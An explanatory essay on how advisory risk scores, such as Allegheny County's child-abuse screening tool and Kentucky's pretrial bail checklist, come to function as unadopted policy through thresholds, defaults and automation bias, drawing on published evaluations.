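# How automated risk scores become institutional policy, and what this means for AI oversight

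## What a risk score is and how it can come to act as a rule

A risk score is a number or grade that estimates, from data, how likely a bad outcome is in a single case. Child-protection agencies use risk scores to screen reports of abuse, courts to help decide who waits for trial in jail, and immigration authorities to help decide whom to detain. Social media companies use them to pick out posts for removal, and companies that sell access to AI models run similar software on their customers' requests. Institutions usually introduce a score as advice to a person who still makes the decision. Sometimes the score later comes to determine the outcome, even though nobody with the authority to make that a rule has done so.

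When a worker on the child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, records a report of suspected neglect, a program searches the family's records and returns a score from 1 to 20. The score estimates the chance that a judge will order a child removed from the home within two years. If it is 18 or more and a child under 16 lives there, the screen shows the words "high-risk protocol" instead of the number, and the software preselects an investigation. Supervisors can change that selection and regularly do, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024). On its public page about the program, the *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, the county describes it as a means to "support, not replace, professional judgment".

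That one screen combines four things. The score is an estimate, and later events can show how accurate such estimates are. The threshold, here 18, is the score that triggers the recommendation. The recommendation is the action attached to the score ("investigate"), and it depends on a view about which mistakes are worse. The action is what the county then does, either sending an investigator or not. In Allegheny the recommendation is also a default, meaning the county follows it unless a supervisor overrides it.

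People tend to call the whole bundle "the algorithm". Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, objects that this hides the recommendation, which is a "normative mapping from predictions to actions". Many different recommendations are compatible with the same predictions. Albright, an economist, arranges decision systems on a scale of four steps:

1. No score. Staff decide from whatever else they know.
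2. Score only. Staff see the estimate, with no instruction about how to use it.
3. Score with recommendation. Staff see the estimate and an action that goes with it, and may depart from the action.
4. Score that decides. A rule built on the score fixes the outcome.

Hardening is movement down this list without a formal decision. It produces a de facto policy, a pattern that works as a rule although no accountable body adopted it as one. A legislature that votes to attach a recommendation to a score, as Kentucky's did for bail in 2011, moves its courts down the list openly, through ordinary law-making. Hardening is less visible because the paperwork can stay the same. An office may describe its score as advice for years while its staff gradually stop departing from it.

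### Why a threshold is a policy choice

Any threshold trades one kind of error against another. A false positive is a harmless case that the system flags, and a false negative is a harmful case that it misses. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, set out the standard calculation. Let *c*₁ be the cost of acting against a harmless case and *c*₂ the cost of leaving a harmful one alone. Acting is the better choice when the probability of harm is above

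*p\** = *c*₁ / (*c*₁ + *c*₂).

If missing a harmful case is nine times as bad as investigating a harmless one, the threshold for investigating is a 10% probability of harm. If it is ninety-nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 1%. Data can improve the estimate of a case's probability of harm, but somebody has to judge how bad a needless investigation is compared with an injured child.

Kentucky could have used the same checklist to set very different bail policies for the same defendants, depending on the cut-off it chose. The checklist gave each defendant between 0 and 24 points, and the state recommended release without money bail for everyone below 14. Albright calculates that a cut-off of 4 would have matched what judges were already doing. A cut-off of 2 would have nudged judges towards demanding money more often than before.

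An invented example shows how a threshold works when harm is rare. A company runs a classifier on 1,000,000 cases, of which 1,000 are harmful. A classifier is a model that sorts items into categories and usually gives a confidence score for each. At the threshold the company picked, this classifier catches 90% of the harmful cases and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
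|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

Precision, the share of flagged cases that are flagged correctly, is 900 out of 10,890, or about 8%. Roughly eleven in twelve flags fall on harmless people. The classifier's error rates are respectable, but precision is low because harm is rare. If 100,000 of the million cases were harmful, the same error rates would give a precision of about 91%. Precision measured in one population is therefore a poor guide to precision in another.

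Now suppose the company's staff can review only 2,000 cases. If they pick 2,000 of the flags at random, they will find about 165 of the harmful cases and leave the other 735 unreviewed. More likely, the company will raise the threshold until only 2,000 flags remain. If 600 of those are correct, precision rises to 30%, which looks like an improvement, but the number of missed harmful cases rises from 100 to 400. The company has then set the threshold by the size of its team, without weighing the 300 extra misses against the salaries of more reviewers. It could also keep the old threshold, stop reviewing and act on all 10,890 flags automatically, in which case workload alone would have turned an advisory score into a binding one.

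Limited capacity is sometimes a good reason for a cut-off. Albright gives the example of the American system for allocating housing to homeless people, where officials rank applicants by need and the number of available homes determines how far down the list they get. Bail has no fixed supply, so a bail threshold needs some other justification. Investigations and reviews fall between these cases, since an institution can hire more people but seldom quickly.

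### Why people follow a score

The usual explanation is automation bias, the habit of relying on an automated cue instead of looking carefully. It produces two kinds of mistake. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, gives the standard definitions: an omission error is failing to notice a problem because the software did not flag it, and a commission error is following the software when it is wrong. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* found both in an experiment with prescribing software. Correct alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect ones raised them by 86.6%. When the software failed to give a needed alert, participants missed 28.7% more errors than people working with no alerts at all.

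It is less certain how far this carries over to a hotline or a courtroom. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the size of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and the user's accountability. It also seems to vary with the person. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the American public switched to an AI system's wrong answer in 9.0% of cases and West Point cadets in 3.9%, though the design captured only commission errors. A literature review, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four had all tested experts on tasks from their own field, and the evidence was much weaker where experts doing their real work did show the bias. Many of the strong results came from paid online workers with no stake in the answer.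 Call screeners and judges do have a stake, so blind trust in the machine probably does not fully explain why their decisions drift towards a score.

The effort it takes to disagree may also matter. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked figures presented as an AI system's readings of company emissions tables. Half could reject a figure with one click, while the other half also had to type in the correct value. The second group let more wrong figures through, but their overall accuracy did not fall because they also rejected fewer correct ones. The effect was small, and a bonus for accuracy made no difference.

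Blame is a further cost of disagreeing, and McLaughlin and Spiess add it to the calculation above. Suppose that an official who goes against a recommendation to act, and turns out to be wrong, suffers an extra personal loss *d*: an audit, a newspaper story, a lost election. The official's own threshold for acting then drops to

*c*₁ / (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + *d*).

With *c*₁ at 1, *c*₂ at 9 and *d* at 10, the threshold for investigating falls from 10% to 5%. An official who has taken the recommendation into account and still puts the risk at 7% would, on the merits, leave the family alone, but now investigates. The official can follow the recommendation even while thinking it wrong, and what the official knew about the family then has no effect on the decision. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest withholding recommendations where the algorithm's predictions are least certain, so that officials have no default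 to depart from. Their model is theoretical, but Albright's evidence from Kentucky bail hearings is consistent with it.

### From front-line staff to system designers

Concern about rules that no one formally adopted predates risk scores. The political scientist Michael Lipsky argued in 1980 that the routines of welfare workers, police officers and other front-line officials "effectively become the public policies they carry out". Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, asked who holds that power once agencies use computers. In a street-level bureaucracy, officials meet the public and have wide discretion. In a screen-level bureaucracy, they work through fixed electronic forms, and software does much of the assessment. In a system-level bureaucracy, officials do not handle routine cases, and the people who design the system make the important choices.

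Their main example is the Dutch student grants office. Its officials once knew many applicants personally and could award a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. The office began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print letters. Automating one step forced the office to standardise the step before it, and so on back through the process. By the early 1980s officials were still formally responsible for each application, but in practice they pressed a button to accept the computer's decision. The assessment process was not written into law in detail until a new Student Finance Act in 1986. The preceding years, when officials were already accepting the computer's decisions this way, are a clear case of hardening, even though the computer was applying eligibility rules and not estimating a risk.

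Bovens and Zouridis see gains in this as well as losses. Software rules out informal checks like that of one head of the grants office, who looked out of the window to see whether an applicant had come by car, and they cite research in which expert systems improved the legal quality of decisions. But they worry that designers have to decide what vague legal terms mean, and do so out of sight. The designers' interpretation of the travel-expenses rule for students stayed in use until an administrative court rejected it. Bovens and Zouridis also limit their claim to large agencies that process thousands of cases under laws with an if-then structure, and leave open whether it applies to work such as nursing or policing. Risk scores weaken that limit, because a score with a cut-off gives an if-then form to questions that do not have one, such as whether a child is in danger.

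In *Technological Due Process* (2008), Citron reached a similar conclusion from American law, which has one procedure for making general rules (public notice and comment) and another for deciding individual cases (notice to the person and a hearing). Citron argues that software that applies coded rules to each claim both makes rules and decides cases, without the safeguards of either procedure. Programmers change rules as they translate them into code. Federal law at the time limited unemployed, childless adults to three months of food stamps, with six exceptions that led to further exceptions, and a programmer might well be tempted to code only the three-month limit. In Colorado, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits system between 2004 and 2007. One of them denied public health insurance to patients with breast or cervical cancer based on income limits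 that appeared in no law.

Colorado's eligibility workers reviewed and finalised these decisions, yet hundreds of thousands were wrong. Citron attributes this largely to automation bias, and concludes that a system with a human reviewer differs little in practice from one without. Some of the same evidence suggests another explanation. Workers entered fictitious data to get round the errors, and officials published 5,943 pages of workarounds. They had noticed the computer's mistakes, but seem to have lacked an ordinary way to overrule it.

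The complaint is still current. *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* (Talbert, 2026) describes how the Social Security Administration reconfigured the software that US disability examiners must use, to stop them from mistakenly basing decisions on one particular rule. The agency did not amend the regulation. Talbert would require public rule-making for changes that materially affect outcomes, but not for every threshold adjustment. The move from 10,890 flags to 2,000 in the invented example above would surely count.

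### How to tell that a score has hardened

A risk score can come to act as a rule when the software uses it to preselect an action, because that action becomes the default, which is what happens to a case if nobody does anything. Inattention and overwork both make staff more likely to leave the default in place, so a busy week can change outcomes even if nobody has changed their opinion.

A score is also more likely to act as a rule when departing from it is difficult. A Kentucky judge could override the release recommendation by saying a few words, such as "flight risk", to an officer on the telephone. Some Allegheny screeners told researchers that they were reluctant to do the extra work that disagreement required. Having to write down reasons, get a supervisor's signature or face a later audit makes disagreement harder, and so does the prospect of taking the blame alone. An institution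 can have good grounds for asking for reasons, but if it asks for them only when staff disagree with the score, it makes agreeing easier than disagreeing.

Override rates are easy to misread as evidence of whether a score has become a rule. Allegheny's software marked some reports for "auto screen-in", but the county's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) put the rate at which staff went along with it at 61%. Staff who set a score aside in about two cases out of five are not treating it as a rule. Low override rates are weaker evidence that a score has become a rule, because agreement of 95% might mean that staff have stopped thinking, or that they would have made the same decisions without the score. Distinguishing the two requires comparing the office's decisions with those it made before it had the score, or comparing cases just below the threshold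 with cases just above it. Families who score 17 and 18 differ very little on average, so a sharp jump in investigations between them comes mostly from the protocol.

Finally, it matters who can change the threshold. In Kentucky, that took an act of the legislature, which left a public record and people to hold responsible. In Colorado, state programmers maintained the tables that held the rules. If an engineer or outside vendor can change a threshold in a settings file, and the people who answer for the decisions learn of it late or never, the institution's policy can change without anyone thinking of it as a policy change.

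## The child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, began using its Family Screening Tool in August 2016. The county's Department of Human Services answers the hotline, runs the software and sets the thresholds. It has published its methods and opened its records to outside researchers, so there is good evidence on how the thresholds changed and how closely staff followed them.

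### From the call to the decision

State staff first classify each report, according to Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*. If the allegation meets Pennsylvania's legal definition of abuse, the county must investigate, whatever the risk score. Most reports allege neglect, such as a teacher's report that a pupil keeps arriving at school hungry and unwashed, and the county can choose whether to investigate these. In 2017, 11,751 of the hotline's 15,768 reports were discretionary, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019).

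A county screener writes down the allegation, lists everyone in the household and looks them up in the county's data warehouse. The warehouse links records from 21 sources, including child protection, the county jail, and publicly funded mental-health and addiction treatment. With one click, the screener runs software that scores every child in the home, not only the alleged victim, and displays the highest score. Screeners must run the tool before they finalise a decision. In early 2017 about one report in ten got no score, because the warehouse held nothing on anyone in the family beyond basic facts such as age and address.

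The screener then makes a recommendation and a supervisor decides. This arrangement began in 2016. Before then, screeners mostly gathered information for supervisors, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services. If the information is unclear, the county can send someone to check on the child before deciding whether to open a full investigation. If a supervisor opens one, an investigator from a regional office, who never sees the score, visits the home and talks to relatives and teachers. The investigator has 60 days to finish.

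A typical report takes 30 to 60 minutes to process. Rittenhouse and colleagues point out that screeners almost never learn what happened to the family afterwards. A screener who disagrees with the tool therefore rarely finds out whether they were right, and has little chance to learn when to trust it.

### What the score predicts

The Allegheny County Department of Human Services says on its public page that the score estimates "the likelihood of a child experiencing harm within two years". According to its technical reports, the model more narrowly predicts whether a court would order the child removed from home if the county investigated. Removal is an imperfect measure of harm, because some harmed children stay at home and some children are removed by mistake.

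The original version also predicted whether a family the county did not investigate would be reported again, and the screen showed whichever of the two scores was higher. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services dropped this re-referral score in 2018 and explained why in its methodology report for Version 2. A custody dispute that generated repeated calls could produce a high score. Reporting is also the stage at which Black children are most overrepresented, so a model that predicted reports would carry that imbalance into the score.

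Predicting removals has a different drawback. A court removes a child only after an investigation, so nobody knows what the county would have found in the families it did not investigate. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because earlier decisions determine which cases have a recorded outcome. The consultants who built Version 2 had 82,211 records from 2010 to 2014, each covering one child in one report, but they could use only the 45,801 from reports the county had investigated.

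Suppose 1,000 children have high scores and 1,000 have low scores, and investigating all of them would lead to 100 removals in each group. The score therefore doesn't predict removal. The county investigates 600 of the high scorers and 300 of the low scorers, chosen at random within each group, and removes 60 and 30 children respectively. An analyst who counts removals per report would conclude that high scorers are at twice the risk. Counting only investigated children, as the consultants did, solves this version of the problem, because the removal rate is 10% in both groups.

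Real screeners, however, choose cases based on what the caller tells them rather than at random. If the 300 low-scoring cases they investigate include 60 of the 100 children who needed removing, the recorded rate for low scorers is 20%, double the true rate. Part of what the screeners heard never entered the database, so the analyst cannot correct for it.

The distortion can grow once a tool is in use, because the score influences which families the county investigates and therefore which outcomes are used to train the next version. Harm to low-scoring children becomes less likely to enter the records, while removals of high-scoring children continue and appear to confirm the score. Evaluations have the same weakness. Rittenhouse and colleagues, for instance, count a false negative when the county decides against investigating a report and a child from that report enters foster care within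 six months. That usually requires someone to report the family again and the county to investigate the new report.

The department has argued that removals are "reasonably independent" of its own staff, because a judge orders them and every side has a lawyer. But the judge sees only cases the county has investigated. The consultants also linked the scores to records from the hospital that treats most of the county's children. These records are better evidence because they cover children whether or not the county investigated. Compared with other reported children, those in high-risk reports had 1.73 times the odds of later being treated for an injury, 1.46 times the odds for an injury classed as abusive, and 1.71 times the odds for self-harm or attempted suicide. The link with injuries was weaker for Black children (1.41) than for others (1.89).

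As a check, the consultants looked at cancer, which maltreatment does not cause. They found no clear link with the score overall, but among non-Black children the odds were 1.68 times higher, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. The score seems to carry information about danger to children, though it may also pick up other differences in health or hospital use.

### How the thresholds and labels changed

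In Version 1, the screen showed the number and the words "mandatory screen-in" whenever any child's removal score reached 18. ("Screening in" a report means investigating it.) The department chose this cut-off to capture as many children as possible who were at raised risk of fatal or near-fatal injury. Supervisors could always override the label, so "mandatory" was never accurate, and the department itself began printing the word in quotation marks. Version 2 replaced the label with "high-risk protocol" and hid the number, so staff could no longer tell an 18 from a 20. It also made not investigating the default for low scores.

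| Period | High scores | Low scores |
|---|---|---|
| August 2016 to November 2018 | "Mandatory screen-in" if any child's removal score is 18 or more; number shown | No default |
| From November 2018 | "High-risk protocol" if the score is 18 or more and a child is under 16; number hidden | "Low-risk protocol" if the score is under 11 and every child is at least 12; number hidden |
| From October 2019 | Unchanged | "Low-risk protocol" if the score is 12 or less and every child is at least 7; number hidden |

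The Allegheny County Department of Human Services says in its 2024 research summary that its own leadership drove these changes, with input from front-line staff and data analysis. The October 2019 change was substantial because it extended the default of not investigating to families with much younger children. Rittenhouse and colleagues give the date in a footnote.

Official accounts disagree on several details. The methodology report puts the start of Version 2 in November 2018, while Allegheny County's *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019) puts it in December. The methodology report also applies the high-risk protocol to children "16 years or younger" but, in the same table, gives the on-screen wording as "under age 16". According to the department's evaluation summary, the automatic recommendation applied to scores "above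 18", which would exclude 18 itself. Rittenhouse and colleagues give the original low-risk cut-off as below 10 in a footnote and below 11 in their main text. These discrepancies are small, but the default for a family with a 16-year-old or a score of 10 could differ depending on which document matches what the programmers entered.

The high-risk protocol also affects more families than the cut-off suggests. Each score from 1 to 20 covers 5% of the child records, so scores of 18 to 20 cover 15%. But when Version 2 began, the high-risk protocol applied to 24% of reports and the low-risk protocol to 4%. The high-risk share is probably above 15% because the screen uses the highest score among the children, so a family with four children has four chances to reach the cut-off.

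Departing from the high-risk default is harder than departing from the low-risk one. A supervisor who decides not to investigate a high-risk family has to justify the override in writing, and the department reviews these overrides. Staff can investigate a low-risk family without a supervisor's approval, according to Rittenhouse and colleagues. Supervisors sign off on screening decisions anyway, so the practical difference is mostly the written justification and the later review. The asymmetry makes sense if a missed case of abuse is much worse than a needless investigation. But it means that reviewers of overrides mainly see decisions not to investigate, and fear of blame, which also affects bail judges, adds to the pressure on staff to investigate.

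The Allegheny County Department of Human Services says it chose defaults with an override because it worried that the score "would have too much power in decision-making". By April 2019, however, it reported that the defaults had "led to only minimal additional concurrence with the model" and that it was considering a stronger approach for very high and very low scores. It was also exploring whether to show the score to managers of investigations, or to use it in place of the state's required risk assessment. The department had apparently begun to treat disagreement with its advisory score as a shortfall, and it was at least considering making the score more binding. The score does not seem to have spread to investigations, since neither investigators nor caseworkers ever see it, according to the department's 2024 summary.

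### How far staff follow the score

Staff agreed with 61% of automatic screen-ins from 1 December 2016 to 29 November 2018, all under Version 1. They investigated 47% of the reports in the next band down ("high"), 42% of the medium ones, 31% of the low ones and 23% of those with no score. The department explains the overrides by saying that many children in the top band were older and had long histories with child protection, but screeners did not consider the new allegation to be abuse or neglect.

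In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) retrospectively scored reports from before the tool existed to provide a baseline. They studied 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, excluding those the county had to investigate by law. Before the tool, staff investigated 58% of the reports that would have landed in the mandatory band. Afterwards, they investigated 71%. The overall rate stayed at about 45%, so the county was investigating different families rather than more families.

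The 13-point rise may overstate the tool's effect. De-Arteaga and colleagues credit the tool with the increase because they saw no sign of other policy changes at the time, but the county's evaluation summary lists several. Screeners had begun making recommendations, and home checks before a decision became compulsory only for families with a child under 4, instead of under 7.

The same paper makes use of an accident. For part of this period a software fault fed wrong inputs into the model, often zeros where a family had a history, and staff saw scores that were too high or too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the correct scores and compared them with what staff did:

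- When the screen showed "mandatory", staff investigated 66% of the time. When it showed "mandatory" by mistake, they investigated 57% of the time.
- Among reports displayed as 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, and about 30% of the rest.
- In the families whose displayed score was too low, investigators went on to open a case more than half the time. For the other investigated families in that range, the figure was 15%.

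Staff who always followed the score would have treated correct and incorrect scores alike. Screeners could do better without noticing the fault, because the families' true histories were still in the database and screeners who had learned the job before 2016 were used to reading them. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later, who have always had a score to look at, would do as well. This seems to me the most important open question about the tool.

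Staff investigated reports that belonged in the mandatory band about equally often whatever score the screen showed, even when it was more than 12 points too low. This is puzzling, because if the mandatory label had caused the rise from 58% to 71%, the investigation rate should have been lower when the label was hidden. Perhaps the other changes of 2016 mattered more than the label, or perhaps these families' histories were unusually easy to recognise.

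Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues observed and interviewed the screeners for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022). According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' summary of the findings, some screeners felt pressure to follow the tool and thought that managers discounted their feedback. They did not know which data went into the score, and some reran the tool with slightly different details to work out what changed it. They also relied heavily on the story behind each allegation when deciding whether to follow the score. Screeners can feel pressure and still override the tool often, and the override rate does not show how many more overrides there would have been without that pressure.

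Under pressure, screeners fell back on their old habits rather than on the software, which the idea of automation bias would not predict. In late 2017, short of staff and facing more calls, they stopped following the full procedure and sorted reports into piles by how serious the allegation sounded. Some reports in the "not serious" pile got a high score when somebody ran the tool a week or two later. The department found out partly by luck, and then began monitoring how long reports waited for a score.

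### Black and white families

The evidence on race is the most disputed. Rittenhouse and colleagues compared 79,725 discretionary reports from January 2010 to September 2019, before and after the tool was introduced. Before its introduction, reports involving a Black child were 10.9 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than reports involving only white children. The tool reduced that gap by 3.3 points overall and by 6.0 points among reports with scores of 18 to 20, about two-thirds of the gap in that band. Rittenhouse and colleagues conclude that the high-risk default accounted for much of the reduction, because it left screeners less room to treat similar families differently.

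The gap in removals within three months of a report fell by about 1.7 points, or roughly half. This estimate uses reports of legally defined abuse as a comparison group, since the county investigates all of those regardless of the score. The result is less certain than the one for investigations and is statistically significant only at the 10% level. In the year-by-year figures, the overall investigation gap fell sharply in 2016 and then partly returned, although the improvement among high scorers lasted.

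The narrower gap seems to have come largely from investigating more high-risk white families. By the paper's measure, false negatives fell by 22% for white families and 11% for Black families. In the top band, investigations that did not lead to foster care became more common for both groups. Whether that is a drawback depends on whether those families got useful help.

The paper discloses that two of its three authors, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, built the tool under contract and still work with the county. That is a reason for care but not for dismissing the paper, whose estimates are more modest than those in a 2023 draft that the county's 2024 summary still quotes. A Stanford team, which the county hired separately, evaluated the first 18 months of full use. In its account of that evaluation, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services highlights a smaller racial gap in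 the opening of cases. The evaluators were more guarded, reporting "no large or consistent differences across race/ethnic or age-specific subgroups". They found that screeners made moderately better choices about whom to investigate and slightly worse ones about whom to leave alone, and were no more consistent with one another.

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared what staff decided with what the tool would have done alone, and credited staff with the narrower racial gap. Rittenhouse and colleagues call this comparison purely theoretical, because the county never intended the tool to work without people. But the two findings are compatible, since staff with the tool may treat families more equally than staff did before it, and also more equally than the tool would alone. If so, the county should be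 wary of pushing staff to agree with the score more often, because some of the overrides it would lose reduce the gap.

### Objections and the county's replies

Critics also object to what goes into the score. Researchers from the American Civil Liberties Union and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group examined the tool in *The Devil is in the Details* (Gerchick and colleagues, 2023). According to *Incident 502*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, they found that the tool led to higher investigation rates for Black families and higher scores for households with disabled residents. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes the further argument that families appear in public records partly because they are poor, so a model built on those records can treat poverty as grounds for suspicion. It also notes reports of legal scrutiny over the tool's use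 of disability information. The Associated Press raised concerns about race in its 2022 reporting on the tool.

The tool's creators reply that these records make the predictions more accurate. Gerchick and colleagues answer that choosing accuracy over other aims is a value judgement that people can reasonably contest. The county adds that using services does not automatically raise a score. Under Version 1, receiving public benefits was associated with a lower score for 45% of families. Version 2 dropped the benefits data and most of the behavioural-health data, though mainly because the records' format had changed and they no longer matched those used to build the model. The county has never used race as an input, but it acknowledges that some inputs, such as criminal history, are correlated with race.

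Stapleton, Lee and colleagues (2022) held seven discussion groups with 35 people, including parents, lawyers and social workers, for *Imagining New Futures Beyond Predictive Systems in Child Welfare*. The participants were mostly hostile to the tools, which they saw as extending surveillance by an agency that punishes more than it helps. They wanted a say in whether the county used the tools, and thought families could make better use of the money. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services responds that many of these worries do not appear justified, and that nobody had shown the participants the evidence of smaller racial gaps.

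That response answers only part of the criticism. A smaller gap between Black and white families is little evidence of a smaller gap between families who use public clinics and families who pay privately for the same treatment, whose records the county does not hold. The response also does not address who should decide. The county did hold public meetings before launch and commission an ethics review, which approved the tool. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, the reviewers approved it mainly because it was more accurate than the alternatives, so not using it would raise its own ethical problems. That reasoning will not persuade someone who objects to the investigations themselves.

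### A trial in Colorado, and tools that other states dropped

None of the Allegheny studies randomly assigned families to have a score or not. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, did so in Larimer County, Colorado, with a similar tool that Vaithianathan's team had also built. Between November 2020 and March 2022 they randomised 4,681 children by household. Staff could look up a score from 1 to 20 for half the households but not for the other half.

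The tool came without a threshold, default or recommended action, so it ranks as "score only" on Albright's scale, one step above Allegheny's. Teams of about five people read the full allegation aloud before anyone opened the score, then talked until they agreed. Teams did not have to use the tool, but they consulted it in at least 73% of cases.

Grimon and Mills avoided the selective labels problem by measuring the results in statewide hospital records, which exist whether or not the county investigates. Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injury. That difference falls just short of conventional statistical significance (*p* = 0.068), but an index combining six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment also improved (*p* = 0.046). The number of investigations did not change. More surprisingly, staff did not investigate children with high scores any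 more often than before. Notes from the meetings suggest that, with the score, teams no longer had to dig through a family's history and spent more of the discussion on what had changed in the home.

Grimon and Mills also estimated what would have happened if the county had required an investigation for every score above some threshold. They conclude that the teams' decisions were probably better than such a rule, for both child safety and equal treatment. A high score indicates that a child is at risk, but not that another investigation will help. Many of the highest-scoring children already had open cases, and 30% had been through an investigation in the previous year.

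The results on race are weaker. Staff who had the scores investigated low-scoring Black children much less often than staff who didn't, but only 170 children in the trial were Black, and some comparisons rest on groups as small as 23. The differences in harm between racial groups also shrank, but not by a statistically significant amount.

Comparing the two counties does not show that a bare score works better than a default, because they differ in too many other ways, including the use of group discussion in one and a screener and supervisor in the other. In Allegheny, the default also seems to be what reduced the racial gap. A cleaner test would compare families just above and just below Allegheny's threshold, and Rittenhouse is now working on such a study.

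Other states have given up such tools. Illinois dropped one called Rapid Safety Feedback in 2017, after the head of its child-welfare agency told the *Chicago Tribune* that it did not seem to be predicting much. Oregon halted its tool in 2022 over concern that it could disproportionately affect Black families, and California abandoned plans for one partly for the same reason. Rittenhouse and colleagues argue that such concerns should not automatically rule a tool out. They also warn other agencies not to assume that Allegheny's results would carry over, particularly to a tool with no default.

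## Bail decisions in Kentucky and other US courts

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides the terms on which the defendant can leave jail before trial. If the judge sets money bail, the defendant must deposit a sum with the court, and people who cannot raise it stay in jail. Otherwise, the defendant can leave on a promise to return to court, sometimes with conditions such as drug tests. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues note in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) that the judge's decision does not by itself determine who is released. Some defendants pay bail and leave, while others who owe nothing stay in jail because immigration authorities have asked the jail to hold them.

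A pretrial risk score estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or face a new arrest before the case ends. Courts adopted these scores hoping to release more people without increasing crime. Albright cites an estimate that handing bail decisions to a predictive algorithm would cut jail populations by 42% with no change in crime rates. But judges still make the decisions, so any gain depends on how they respond to the score.

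### Kentucky's checklist and House Bill 463

In Kentucky, a pretrial officer employed by the courts interviews the defendant, calculates a risk score and phones a judge within 24 hours of the booking. The defendant is not on the call, and the judge decides in a few minutes. From March 2011 the score came from twelve yes-or-no questions. Officers told judges only whether the risk was low (0 to 5 points), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 to 24). A pending case added 7 points, enough by itself for a moderate rating. The lack of a verified local address added 2, and a previous felony conviction added 1.

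House Bill 463 took effect on 8 June 2011, after Kentucky's incarcerated population had grown sharply for a decade. The law required officers and judges to discuss the risk level during their telephone call, which had previously been optional. It also recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk, and made no recommendation for people at high risk. Kentucky thus moved from a score alone to a score with a recommendation on Albright's four-step scale.

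The legislature was asking for a large change. About 90% of cases were rated low or moderate risk, but judges had been granting release without money bail (Albright's "lenient bail") in only 32%.

### The first effects and how they faded

Megan Stevenson, a law professor, first evaluated the law in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). According to The Intercept (2020), the share of people released without posting bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months, and by more among those the tool rated low or moderate risk. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of that increase had disappeared. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson told the outlet. Ashley Spalding of the Kentucky Center for Economic Policy, a research group, had also noticed judges overriding the tool.

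This is the opposite of hardening, because the state's formally adopted recommendation lost influence over decisions while the law stayed in place. Habit may not be the only explanation. In July 2013 Kentucky replaced its checklist with another tool, the Public Safety Assessment, which might have given a different rating to defendants the checklist would have rated moderate risk. Some of the decline could therefore reflect the change of tool.

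Practice also varied within the state. *Disparate Justice*, a Kentucky Center for Economic Policy report subtitled "Where Kentuckians Live Determines Whether They Stay in Jail", puts the share of cases with money bail at nearly 60%. A single agency handles pretrial services in all 120 counties under the same state law, so differences between counties must come mostly from the judges or the mix of cases. Stevenson and Doleac (2018), in a policy brief on Kentucky and Virginia, similarly conclude that the effects of risk assessment tools "depend crucially on how judges use them".

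### Separating the recommendation from the score

Stevenson measured the effect of the whole package, while Albright set out to measure the effect of the recommendation alone. This is rarely possible because institutions tend to introduce a score and a recommendation together. In Kentucky, however, the checklist, its weights and its cut-offs stayed the same from 18 March 2011 to 30 June 2013. A defendant with 10 points was rated a moderate risk both before and after the law, but the rating came with a recommendation to release only after it.

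The first research design, called differences-in-differences, uses high-risk defendants as a comparison group because the law recommended nothing for them. If something else, such as crowded jails, had made judges more lenient in June 2011, high-risk defendants should have received lenient bail more often too. The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants who received lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points more than the share in the comparison group. That is an increase of about 50% relative to their starting rate of 31%.

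Judges still did not treat the recommendation as a rule. An increase of 15 percentage points from 31% puts the rate of lenient bail at 46%, so judges went against the recommendation in roughly half the cases it covered. Among defendants with 13 risk points, just inside the moderate level, lenient bail rose from 18% to about 28%. These defendants had the same recommendation as those with no points, but judges followed it much less often.

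The comparison has two weaknesses. First, House Bill 463 ran to about 150 pages and, among other changes, required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences. Albright excluded those offences and still had more than 130,000 cases. The second weakness is harder to fix. The checklist had changed in March 2011, so there are less than three months of usable data from before the law, a short period for checking that the two groups had been moving in parallel.

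The second design compares defendants just below and just above the cut-off between 13 and 14 points. Their records are similar, but after June 2011 only those below the cut-off got the recommendation. Those below it were also labelled "moderate" instead of "high", and fewer of them had a previous felony conviction. Both differences also existed before the law, so Albright measured the gap in lenient bail at the cut-off in each period and subtracted one from the other.

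| Gap in lenient bail between defendants just below and just above the cut-off | Before the law | After the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate/high cut-off (label differs; recommendation differs only after the law) | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |
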